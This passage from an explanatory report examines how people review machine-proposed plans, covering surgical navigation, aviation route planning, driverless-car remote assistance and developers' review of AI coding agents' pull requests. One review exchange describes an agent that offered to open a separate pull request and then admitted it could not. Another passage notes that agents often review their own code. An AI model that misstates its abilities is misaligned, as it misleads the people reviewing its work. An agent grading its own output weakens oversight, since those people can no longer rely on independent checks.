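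Acclarent denies the claims and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system, its AI and any injury. It says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Both suits were still in progress when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026.

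The reports and lawsuits are documented, but the reasons for them have not been established. Reports rose from under three a year to about 25, but without the number of operations, nobody can calculate how much the rate per operation changed. Wider use of the system or more diligent reporting would also raise the count, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident. The agency cautions that the reports often lack detail and cannot establish blame by themselves.

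The position of an instrument on the screen depends on registration and tracking, and both can fail in a system without AI. The AI features that Acclarent advertised identify anatomy and calculate paths. The system could therefore show an instrument in the wrong place for reasons unrelated to the AI, unless the software update also affected how the system locates instruments. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records a recall that began in September 2023, but a recall is not evidence against the AI in particular.

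Like the incident reports in radiotherapy, the FDA's records may leave out errors that people caught in time, so they can't show how often surgeons miss wrong guidance. Trials before release could measure this, but Reuters notes that the FDA doesn't require most AI-enabled devices to be tested on patients. Manufacturers can instead cite similar devices that the agency has already authorised, including ones without AI.

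## How well do pilots, controllers and remote operators judge machine-proposed routes?

An airliner's *flight management system* is a computer that stores the route and works out how to fly it. The route is a sequence of waypoints, which are named positions that the system looks up in a navigation database. The system uses the waypoints, the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds to compute a path, suitable altitudes, arrival times and the fuel left at each point. The autopilot can then follow the path.

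Crews rarely fly the original route exactly. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) explain in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* that storms move, traffic builds up and runways close. To change the route, a pilot enters a new waypoint. On a Boeing aircraft, the system draws the changed route as a dashed line on the map display, and the aircraft keeps to the old route until a pilot presses the EXEC key. On an Airbus aircraft, the pilot similarly confirms a temporary flight plan.

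Pilots should review the change before that confirmation. Airlines generally expect one pilot to enter the change and the other to check it. The second pilot compares the waypoints with the chart and the air traffic controller's clearance, and checks whether the dashed line goes where it should. The length and direction of each leg can reveal an error, such as a waypoint that should be ten miles ahead but appears 130 miles to the left.

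Monitoring the autopilot afterwards is a different task from judging the route. The pilots check that the aircraft follows the route, holds the right altitude and is in the right mode. All of these checks can pass even if the route leads to the wrong place, just as a radiotherapy plan can give the full dose to a target with the wrong margin.

### The wrong beacon at Cali

On 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died. Colombia's civil aviation authority published the official report in 1996.

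According to that report, a controller offered the crew a more direct approach to a different runway from the one they had prepared for. They accepted, which left them little time to descend and set up the new approach. The approach passed over a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart identified by the letter R. One of the pilots entered R into the flight management system. But the database stored Rozo under its full name, so the entry brought up a list of other beacons. The first was Romeo, near Bogotá, more than 130 miles away.

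The pilot selected Romeo and activated the route without verifying it or getting the other pilot's approval, which the airline's procedures required. The aircraft turned left in the dark, towards the mountains. The crew noticed something was wrong and turned back to the right, but they had kept descending and hit a ridge before they got back to the valley.

The flight management system was not an AI planner. It carried out a waypoint that a pilot had selected, and it had no view on whether flying there was a good idea. Cali is therefore a case of a route change activated without adequate checking, not of a crew deferring to a machine's recommendation. (The order of the list may have helped to mislead the pilot, since the first item on a list is easy to take for the expected one.)

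A second pilot's check could have caught the error, because the new course visibly led well away from the approach, but it would have addressed only part of what went wrong. When a pilot selected a direct course to a waypoint, the system removed all the intermediate waypoints from the display, including ones the crew needed for orientation, which made their position harder to follow. The report lists this as a contributing factor, along with the different names on the chart and in the database. Its probable causes include poor planning of the approach, the failure to abandon it despite many warning signs, and the failure to go back to basic radio navigation once the computer had become confusing.

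### Thirty pilots and three planning tools

At Cali the pilots thought of the route change themselves. Layton and colleagues studied what happens when a computer proposes one. They built a flight-planning program that showed routes on a weather map and calculated the time and fuel for each. Thirty airline pilots from eight major airlines took part, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly gave ten pilots each of three versions:

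- With the sketching version, the pilot clicked on waypoints to draw a route, and the computer filled in details such as altitude, arrival time and fuel.
- The request version could also find a route. The pilot set the worst turbulence and rain to accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had both tools, but the computer also showed a suggested route at the start, based on avoiding all turbulence and rain.

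Every pilot then worked through the same four flights in the same order, thinking aloud. The instructions for the automatic version allowed pilots to accept the original route, accept the suggested one or develop their own.

The first flight, from Portland to the Chicago area, had a solid line of thunderstorms in its way. All 30 pilots went north of it. Nine of the ten pilots with the request version chose the computer's northern route, as did nine of the ten with the automatic version. Only two of the ten who sketched ended up with that route. Six of the others stayed further from the storm.

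Layton and colleagues trace this difference to one waypoint, where a pilot could turn towards the destination or continue further north. Pilots who sketched their routes had to choose the next leg there, so they zoomed in, saw that the shorter leg ran close to the forecast storm, and asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Nearly all the pilots with a computed route looked at it on the national map, saw that it cleared the storm and saved fuel, and accepted it. They had the same weather data, but their task didn't require them to look closely at that leg.

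The researchers call all of these routes reasonable. They say they failed to predict the more cautious choice because they too had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast.

The computer helped on the second flight, from Oakland, where a line of storms again blocked the way. The gap to the south looked easier, but it had headwinds, and the northern route had tailwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched a route went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of those ten never looked at the wind map. With the automatic version, all ten pilots went north.

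### A poor route between two storms

For the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers chose weather that would lead the computer to make a poor suggestion. Thunderstorms covered a large area and were changing unpredictably. The program treated the forecast as certain, so its search for a route free of turbulence and rain produced an eastern one between two severe storms. A western route was better because those storms could have merged, and the eastern route also passed very close to another area of intense weather in the forecast.

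One of the ten pilots who sketched chose the poor eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could request a route and four of the ten who saw it suggested at the start.

The numbers are so small that, if the tools made no difference, a gap at least as large as one against four in the predicted direction would arise about 15% of the time. The result is better evidence when combined with what the pilots said and did, which is the most informative part of the study.

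The obvious explanation is that a suggestion stops people from looking for alternatives. It fits the first flight but not the third. The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten, who worked out routes in detail in more than one general direction, such as north and south of a storm:

| Flight | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portland to Chicago area | 4 | 0 | 0 |
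| Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Total, out of 40 | 23 | 13 | 22 |

An early suggestion was associated with a narrower search on the first two flights and a wider one on the last two. Over all four flights, the pilots with the automatic version explored about as much as those who sketched, and the pilots who had to ask for a route explored least. The comparison probably slightly overstates how much the pilots with the automatic version explored, because they started with one new route already on the screen and needed only one more in another direction to count as having explored several.

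Nine of the ten pilots who saw the poor suggestion looked at an alternative, but four of the ten still chose the poor route. Layton and colleagues report that several of these four noted the suggested eastern route, created a western one, and rejected the western one because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. Having found no other plausible option, they accepted the suggestion by default, without asking what would happen if the storms on either side grew.

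Psychologists call this strategy *elimination by aspects*. A person rejects an option because it fails on one criterion, instead of weighing all the options on all the criteria. This favored the program's suggestion, which survived because it came first and was not tested in the same way. The program had also built the route to avoid forecast turbulence and rain, so a pilot who used the forecast to check for them would find nothing wrong and would miss the actual flaw, which was that the route depended on the forecast being right.

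One pilot who accepted the suggestion said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. He evidently had the knowledge to judge the plan but did not use it at the time.

Layton and colleagues argue that calling the pilots' acceptance of the suggestion "overreliance" explains too little, because they did not accept it blindly. That seems right, and it affects how to fix the problem. A warning to consider alternatives would have done little for nine pilots who were already considering them, but asking "what if the forecast is wrong?" might have done more.

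Having pilots sketch their own routes didn't prevent every mistake either. The pilot who sketched the poor eastern route chose one waypoint at a time to avoid the nearest storm, and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another pilot who sketched a route went all the way around the eastern side of the weather and used 24% more fuel than the western route would have needed. Some pilots looked at the forecast map to plan the first minutes of the flight, when they needed the current map.

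The automatic version therefore helped with wind and fuel but did harm where the program's model of the weather was too simple. The meta-analysis of degrees of automation found a similar trade-off between routine work and failures. The benefit and the harm are hard to weigh against each other, because losing eight minutes is much less serious than flying between two severe thunderstorms.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how the team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) reported on both groups and concluded that an early suggestion can affect how people assess the situation as well as how they evaluate the alternatives. Designers who know that a program will sometimes fail often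 rely on a person to make the final decision, but this safeguard is weaker if the program's suggestion has already shaped the person's judgement.

### Helping pilots before they need a plan

Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer should show the best route in each direction, so that pilots would have to compare them. They also suggested a warning when a route runs close to a developing storm. But they cautioned that people may focus on the options they are given and miss a better one, or fail to notice that one of the options is poor.

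Another approach is to help pilots with the steps that lead to a decision instead of recommending one. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this on diversions, in which a flight cannot reach its destination and the pilots must choose another airport. Many airlines train pilots to make such decisions in a fixed order. They gather the facts, list the options, weigh risks and benefits, and pause before deciding. Recommending an airport gives pilots the end of this sequence first, so they have to reason backwards from it.

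Thirty-two professional pilots made a series of diversion decisions with four versions of an assistance system. The simplest listed the surrounding airports with their weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel. The second ranked the airports once an emergency began and recommended up to three. Pilots could see and change its criteria, and it highlighted in yellow or red any that an airport barely met or failed. The third gave no recommendations but pointed out possible limitations at nearby airports throughout the flight, including while everything was normal. The fourth combined these hints with recommendations in an emergency.

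With the continuous hints, pilots thought more about matters the system did not cover. They also decided faster when the hints came with recommendations. By the time a recommendation appeared, they had been following conditions at the airports and had something to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues also found that this benefit is easily lost if the forward reasoning is disrupted. The pilots' comments suggested that they wanted help gathering information quickly more than they wanted a recommendation.

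This fits the older experiment, where the pilots who had worked through the details saw the risk at the waypoint near the storm. It does not show that continuous hints would have helped the pilots on the way to San Antonio. The accuracy of a hint about airport weather depends on the forecast, and making a decision faster does not necessarily improve it.

### When controllers reject their own solutions

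The fourth flight in Layton and colleagues' experiment had no right answer. A storm near Dallas was drifting slowly north-east. The computer suggested the northern route around it, which was about three minutes shorter. The southern route used about 2% more fuel but kept clear of the storm's path. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route at a higher altitude. Pilots who turned down the computer's suggestion were choosing a different balance of time and risk rather than correcting an error.

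In a study published in 2016, Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn measured how often air traffic controllers would reject a sound plan even if it matched their own preferences. Sixteen controllers first worked through simulated traffic in which aircraft were on course to come too close to one another, and the researchers recorded how each controller solved the problem. In a later session, the controllers met the same situations again, this time with advice that seemed to come from an automated system. Some of the advice was a replay of the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest came from a colleague who had solved the problem differently. The researchers rotated the airspace on the screen and renamed the waypoints so that the controllers would not recognise the situations.

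Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But they still rejected about a quarter of their own.

Some of these rejections could reflect distrust of machines, since the controllers believed that the advice was automated. Others could reflect inconsistency: given the same two aircraft, a controller may turn one left on Monday and the other right on Thursday, with equally good results. The knee surgeons were also inconsistent when they edited the same plans three times. A controller could also have noticed a real weakness in the earlier solution on second viewing, which would make the rejection an improvement.

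The result suggests that a planner could copy a reviewer's methods and still have many of its plans rejected. Rejections, like surgeons' edits, are therefore a poor guide to faults. If one plan in ten is faulty, a reviewer who rejects every faulty plan and a quarter of the sound ones will reject more than twice as many sound plans as faulty ones. Using those rejections to correct the planner would mostly teach it the reviewer's passing preferences.

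If a reviewer judges the same assessment differently on two viewings, one of those judgments must be wrong, provided the question has a definite answer. But a reviewer can reasonably accept a route on one viewing and reject it on another, so counting every rejection of a workable route as a false alarm makes reviewers look worse than they are.

### Two plans for a group of vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on various missions. For each mission, a software agent offered a top recommendation and a second plan, one of which was correct. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of *transparency*, meaning how much the agent revealed about its plans. The lowest level showed the basic plans. The next added the agent's reasons,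 and the highest also showed what the agent expected to happen and how uncertain it was.

In three of every eight missions, the top recommendation was wrong because the agent did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence. Someone who always accepted the top plan would be right in five of eight missions (62.5%), making every possible correct acceptance but no correct rejections.

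As the agent revealed more information, participants more reliably accepted the top plan when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The added information therefore helped them tell good plans from bad ones, rather than simply making them more willing to accept. Response times and workload did not rise, although participants had more to read, and their trust in the agent increased.

The result is encouraging, but the task was easier for reviewers than most plan review. Participants had the information that exposed a bad plan, so they could compare it with the agent's reasons and see what the agent had left out. By contrast, the pilots with the poor eastern route were not told that the forecast was unreliable. The agent was also wrong often enough to keep participants alert, and whenever they doubted its first choice, a correct plan was shown beside it.

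### Remote help for driverless cars

With driverless cars, a human sometimes proposes the route and the car's software can accept or reject it. The car plans its own route through traffic and usually drives without human help, but it can contact a remote worker when it meets something it cannot interpret, such as an unusual road closure. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, said in 2024 that its remote workers answer questions from the car about its surroundings. They can also tell it that a lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane or, in the most complex situations, propose a path. The software stays in control of the driving and can reject a path that it assesses as unsafe.

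Sometimes a remote operator makes the plan and the car reviews it, and at other times the operator gives only an assessment, which the car uses to make its own plan.

Known mistakes by remote workers have involved such answers and instructions. In San Francisco in January 2024, a remote worker missed a red light and told a Waymo car to proceed, and the car entered the junction. A moped rider coming the other way braked and fell, though the vehicles did not touch. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its warning signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board.

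Both paths, straight through a junction and past a parked bus, were easy to plan and would look normal on a map. The error was in a premise behind the plan, as it was with the weather forecast on the way to San Antonio. A remote worker also has to establish that premise from camera images, often within seconds and without having seen the scene develop.

The car can decline a bad path, but this gives limited protection against this kind of mistake. Its software can check a proposed path against the obstacles its sensors detect, and reject one that would hit a wall or another car. It is much less able to check an answer about the bus's signals, because it sent the question when its own reading of them was uncertain.

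## How closely do developers review code changes written by AI agents?

In a pull request, a person or an agent edits a copy of a program and asks the project's maintainers to merge the edits into the original. A website such as GitHub displays the removed and added lines, runs the project's automated tests, and lets reviewers comment on single lines, request changes or approve. Someone with permission then merges the pull request or closes it. Many projects allow a merge without review.

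Reading the changed lines is easier than understanding what they do in the whole program. Suppose an agent edits a function that looks up customers, so that it returns an empty record for an unknown customer instead of stopping with an error. The new lines are tidy and match the description, but the billing code, in a file the agent didn't change, relied on that error and will now issue invoices with blank customer details. The reviewer can't see this in the changed lines and has to know, or find out, what else uses the function. A physicist reviewing a radiation treatment plan has the same difficulty when the plan leaves out the patient's earlier radiation treatment.

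A code change is a plan, since it doesn't affect users until someone merges it. It is also a finished product, because the computer will run exactly the code that the reviewer saw, whereas a surgeon's drill can stray from the approved path. Agents can also write a plan in ordinary language before they start coding. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, learned from interviews that some developers skim this plan because they expect to inspect the code later. Skimming the plan is reasonable only if they do inspect the code.

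### How much code agents write

Coding agents are now common in public software projects. A study of more than 120,000 repositories, which store a program's code and its history, estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted agents by February 2026 (cited in Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026, *Who Finishes the Job?*).

Counting agents' contributions is hard because people often submit them under their own names. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, collected about 349,000 pull requests, opened between January 2025 and May 2026, that changed infrastructure code (the files that set up servers, networks and access rights). About a third of those that seemed to come from people came from simple automation bots, which do tasks such as updating version numbers. Of the rest, 12.3% carried traces of an AI agent, and the share was growing.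 By these counts, undisclosed agent changes outnumbered disclosed ones by more than two to one.

Most research on how people review agents' code uses AIDev, a public dataset of agent pull requests on GitHub. Its most studied part contains 33,596 pull requests to projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Most date from the first seven months of 2025. Agents have become far more capable since then, so findings from this dataset describe how people reviewed code from weaker agents.

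Maintainers merged 71.5% of the 33,596 pull requests and closed 21.6% without merging, and 6.9% were still open, as Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, report. The rates differ greatly between agents, according to Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*:

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% |
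| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% |

Codex wrote almost two thirds of the pull requests, so it dominates the average. Without Codex, the share merged falls to 51%. The share also varied by type of task. Maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to make a program faster.

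Codex's pull requests also got the quickest decisions, with a median of under an hour, compared with 9 hours for Devin and 13 for Copilot. A quick decision can mean that nobody read the code, or that the developer who ran the agent read it before opening the pull request, which GitHub would not record.

### Who looks at the changes

Most agent pull requests in AIDev show no sign of human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, sorted them by who had left a review, and then compared agent and human pull requests in the repositories that had both:

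| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Reviewed only by AI | A person took part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By agents, all repositories | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| By agents, shared repositories | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| By people, shared repositories | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

In the shared repositories, people took part in pull requests about equally often whether an agent or a person had written the code. The low overall figure in the first row comes from the other repositories, where people took part in only 10% of agent pull requests and 74% had no recorded review. Many of these may be projects where one developer works alone with an agent and has nobody else to review the changes. Comparing all agent changes with human changes in well-staffed projects would mostly measure the difference between the projects.

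Duma and colleagues classified 26% of human comments on agent pull requests in the shared repositories as instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Someone who tells an agent to run the tests again has taken part in the review but may not have judged the code. The researchers also stress that a maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, so the table shows only recorded reviews.

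More recent data suggest that human review of agent changes has become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed a different collection of repositories over time. In mid-2025, over half of merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen towards the rate for human pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. Agent changes still merged several times faster than human ones and received less discussion, even per changed line.

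In 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agent changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible. Counting the developer as the author seems more apt when the error is in the request itself, since the person who misdescribed the task is poorly placed to notice. Counting the developer as a reviewer is fairer when the agent has simply written bad code.

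### How the choice of projects reverses a result

In the infrastructure study, projects merged 87.4% of the undisclosed agent changes and 78.9% of the human ones. Within the same repository, however, agent changes were 4.0 percentage points less likely to be merged than human changes, after adjustment for size, date and tool. These results can both be true if agent changes are concentrated in projects that merge almost everything.

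Suppose there are two projects. The lenient one merges 95% of human changes and 91% of agent changes, and the strict one merges 70% and 66%. Agents do worse by four points in both. But if 85% of the agent changes go to the lenient project, compared with 35% of the human ones, the overall rates are

$$0.85 \times 91\% + 0.15 \times 66\% \approx 87\%$$

for agents and

$$0.35 \times 95\% + 0.65 \times 70\% \approx 79\%$$

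for people. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The comparison within repositories is the better guide to how maintainers treat agents' work, because it holds the project's habits constant.

Mislabelled authors cause a similar problem. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests that AIDev lists as human after finding that bots or AI agents had written them. A study that keeps such pull requests will make human and agent work look more alike than it is, or shift the human figures toward those for bots.

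### Fewer reviews, longer discussions

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 active projects. Conversations started by a person ran 11.8% longer on agent-written code than on human-written code, which seems to contradict the low coverage.

Coverage is a share of all pull requests, including those that nobody discussed, while conversation length is averaged only over conversations that took place. Only 6,519 of those conversations involved a human reviewing agent-written code. If reviewers skip the simple agent changes and discuss the puzzling ones, coverage will be low and the conversations long.

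Only part of the extra length is scrutiny. Conversations about human code averaged 1.76 comments, so the 11.8% increase for agent code is about one more comment in every five conversations, and that includes the agent's own replies. In one exchange of 16 turns, the agent offered to open a separate pull request, then admitted that it couldn't, which annoyed the reviewer. Reviewers also asked fewer questions about agent changes, and instructions apparently replaced some of the discussion of why the author did something. Attempts to understand the code made up 31% of reviewers' opening comments on human changes and 17% on agent changes. A third of their comments on agent changes made a suggestion without asking anything or naming a weakness, compared with 12% on human changes.

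Reviewers choose what to spend time on. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. They mostly did not reject agent changes on principle, but they wanted a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, answers to their questions, and someone to maintain the code later. The researchers distinguish this *reviewability* from correctness. A correct change may be too large and badly explained for anyone to check in reasonable time, while an unfinished one may be easy to review because its author says what is missing.

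These are stated preferences, and people may be less careful in practice. But some projects have turned them into rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those 118, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

This kind of selection probably also explains why having at least one review was the strongest correlate of merging in Nachuma and Zibran's data. Review can improve a change until it is good enough to merge, but reviewers may also focus on changes that already look promising.

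### What happens as reviewers see more agent code

Reviewers may gradually become less careful if agents' code is usually acceptable. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Habituation at the Gate*, using AIDev data on 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Comments declined most among the reviewers who became more approving.

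The rise in approval of agent pull requests was more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the passage of time. The size of the pull requests hardly changed, so easier changes don't obviously explain the rise. In the same repositories, approval of human pull requests fell while approval of agent ones rose.

However, about 16% of the pull requests in the human comparison were probably not written by humans. The comparison uses 6,618 pull requests, exactly the number Duma and colleagues' human set would have contained before they removed the 1,044 written by bots and agents. There were also only 207 human reviews in the last month.

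The approval rate is also hard to interpret because it is a share of reviews, not of pull requests. A reviewer who comments twice and then approves has an approval rate of one in three. If every pull request ended in one approval, the rise from 30.1% to 36.8% would mean that reviews per pull request fell from 3.3 to 2.7. Better code from the agents would produce this fall, but so would reviewers commenting less for any other reason. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality and acknowledge that reviewers may have been right to relax. They still think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation, because approvals and comments changed together. That seems too strong, since a reviewer with less to correct would also comment less.

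*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, weakens the case further. It found that reviewers left fewer comments, but the remaining ones had not become vaguer or more repetitive. The average comment was about 17.5 words long at both the start and the end, and just as likely to refer to specific code or ask for something concrete. The reviewers may have been sensibly saving effort or failing to check the code, and only a test on code with faults known in advance could show which.

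Agarwal and colleagues found that unreviewed merges became rarer, which they describe as the opposite of habituation. The two results are compatible, because theirs concerns whether anybody reviewed a change and the other concerns how a regular reviewer behaved. A project that began to require a review of every agent change could end up with more reviews, each of them lighter. The periods also barely overlap, because AIDev ends in July 2025, around when the rate of unreviewed merges began to fall.

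### What a merge rate leaves out

Like surgeons' edit rates, merge rates don't distinguish faults that reviewers caught from good work that they rejected. Merge rates are a worse measure, because many decisions to merge or close a pull request have nothing to do with its quality.

Ehsani and colleagues took 600 rejected agent pull requests, of which 562 were still accessible, and looked for the main reason for each rejection:

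| Main reason | Pull requests |
| --- | --- |
| No meaningful human interaction | 228 |
| Another pull request already did the work | 142 |
| Failed automated tests or build | 99 |
| Wrong or incomplete code | 34 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Other | 35 |

Only 34 rejections (6%) happened mainly because the code was wrong or incomplete in some way other than a failed test or build. The 142 duplicates may have contained good code, but rejecting them was not a false alarm because the project had no use for them. The 228 abandoned pull requests were neither catches nor false alarms because nobody judged them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites similar evidence that most rejected agent pull requests were closed without any comment on the code.

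Judgements of the code matter more for bug fixes. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) examined 326 fixes that maintainers had closed without merging. Fifty (15.3%) were wrong or incomplete and 59 failed tests, but the largest group, 72, were closed because another pull request solved the same problem.

Merged pull requests are just as mixed. Maintainers merged the change in 30 of the 60 cases that Nachuma and Zibran read closely, and in all 30 the agent had acted on specific feedback from a reviewer. If that feedback concerned a fault, the reviewer caught it, but the merge rate still counts the pull request as an acceptance. It also counts merged changes with faults that nobody noticed, and merged changes that nobody read. If an unread change is faulty, that is a miss, but it doesn't show how well people review.

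### When the reviewer is also an AI

AI programs now review code as well as write it, and researchers have used merge rates to evaluate these reviewers too. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared agent pull requests that received comments only from AI reviewers with those that received comments only from people. Maintainers merged 45.20% of the first group (127 of 281) and 68.37% of the second (804 of 1,176). The researchers concluded that AI reviewers cannot effectively replace human ones.

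The figures don't support that conclusion. The first group contains only pull requests that no person commented on, so it collects changes that people ignored, and the AI reviewer did not cause them to be ignored. The comparison also leaves out every pull request that someone formally approved or sent back for changes, because AI reviewers in the data did neither. A strict reviewer who caught more faults might well have a lower merge rate than a careless one.

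The pull requests in this study all had comments on their code. Subtracting them from the full dataset shows that projects merged at least 71% of the roughly 30,000 agent pull requests without such comments. Judging by merge rates alone would therefore make having no comments look better than having comments from people.

Chowdhury and colleagues also looked at the 98 pull requests that had only AI comments and were closed without merging. In 60% of them, fewer than a third of the comments contained keywords for serious problems. They attribute the rejections partly to this noise, but they did not analyse the comments on the 127 pull requests that were merged, which may have been just as noisy.

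There is better evidence that developers find AI reviewers' comments less useful. In the 300 projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. AI reviewers made over three times as many suggestions, so about half of all adopted suggestions still came from them. Adoption rates also don't measure correctness, since a developer may ignore good advice from a machine or follow poor advice from a senior colleague.

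In 94% of the 928 conversations where an agent reviewed agent-written code, it was reviewing its own. This is another weakness of AI review, because an agent that misunderstood the task when it wrote the code may misunderstand it in the same way when it reviews it. The radiotherapy errors that every reviewer found hard to see are a similar case.

### Faults that come to light after merging

Later repairs give a rough idea of what reviewers miss. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for pull requests that corrected an earlier merged one within 30 days. They collected later fixes that touched the same files, then used two human annotators and a language model to decide whether each one repaired the earlier change. Of the merged agent pull requests they could follow for 30 days, 22.9% had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had one that passed this check.

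Over the period that could be compared, 3.68% of merged agent changes (74 of 2,012) needed a verified fix, against 2.34% of human ones (95 of 4,063). Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes arrived in the first week. Changes that took more commits, or saved steps, to complete were more likely to need a fix, which may help maintainers decide which changes to check twice.

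The difference is probably real but small in absolute terms, about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merged changes. The ratio adjusts for differences between repositories but not for the type of task. The same agent wrote 70% of the fixes to agent changes, and developers who can request a fix in one sentence may fix small faults that a human author would leave alone. Both groups must have more faults than were counted, because the method finds only those that someone noticed and fixed in a separate pull request within a month.

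Barrak and colleagues found no such gap in infrastructure code when they measured something different, wasteful design such as oversized servers. They matched 2,645 agent changes with human changes from the same repositories. Agents introduced wasteful design in 10.4% of cases and people in 10.3%.

Another approach is to measure how long merged code lasts before someone alters or deletes it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) used this approach to test whether agents write disposable code, which should disappear quickly. According to a summary by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, people and agents modified agent-written code less often than human-written code. Changes to agent-written code were more often corrections than adaptations to new needs, while the reverse was true for human-written code.

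Long survival is ambiguous evidence of quality. Code may last because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite a study in which 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems that automated code checkers could detect were still in the latest version of the program. The survival result also depends on measurement choices, for instance whether a line that has been moved or reformatted counts as the same line. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same team as the survival study, argues that such choices determine the result.

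### Looking for known bugs

The radiotherapy researchers' method of planting errors would suit software well, because a researcher can mix agents' pull requests containing planted bugs with sound ones without harming anyone. No published experiment appears to have done this with human reviewers of agent-written code, so there is no detection rate to compare with the physicists' 67%. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) also notes that repository studies offer limited insight into how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes.

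The closest evidence on humans comes from people who write code with an AI assistant and judge its suggestions as they go. Felder and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which participants with an assistant produced more security vulnerabilities than those without one, yet rated their code as more secure. This is a reason to worry about how well developers review agents' code, but it can't be used to estimate how often they miss faults, because the participants were not searching for faults in a finished change and the assistants of 2023 were much weaker than today's agents.

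*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies the planted-bug experiment to AI reviewers, using five short functions at a time, each with one bug. Some bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step early. Others were mistakes only by the conventions of a particular industry. One function divided an insurance premium by 365 days when the contract called for the actual number of days in the year. Another triggered aircraft maintenance only when both the flight hours and the number of flights had passed their limits, although either should have been enough.

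When four AI models reviewed functions like these without a specification, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how far the rule was from anything visible in the code. The test used too few functions for the exact rates to mean much. The maintenance function runs without error and reads naturally, much as the radiotherapy plans with the wrong margin met all their dose goals. An aircraft engineer might object to it at once, but a programmer who knows nothing about aircraft would have no reason to, even after reading every line carefully.

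## Do people catch an agent's mistakes by reading its plan or its trace?

A developer can read the code an agent writes before anyone runs it, but someone who asks an agent to exchange money or book a trip has no finished product to inspect. They can read the agent's plan before it acts, and its *trace*, the record it shows of the steps it has taken, during the work or afterwards.

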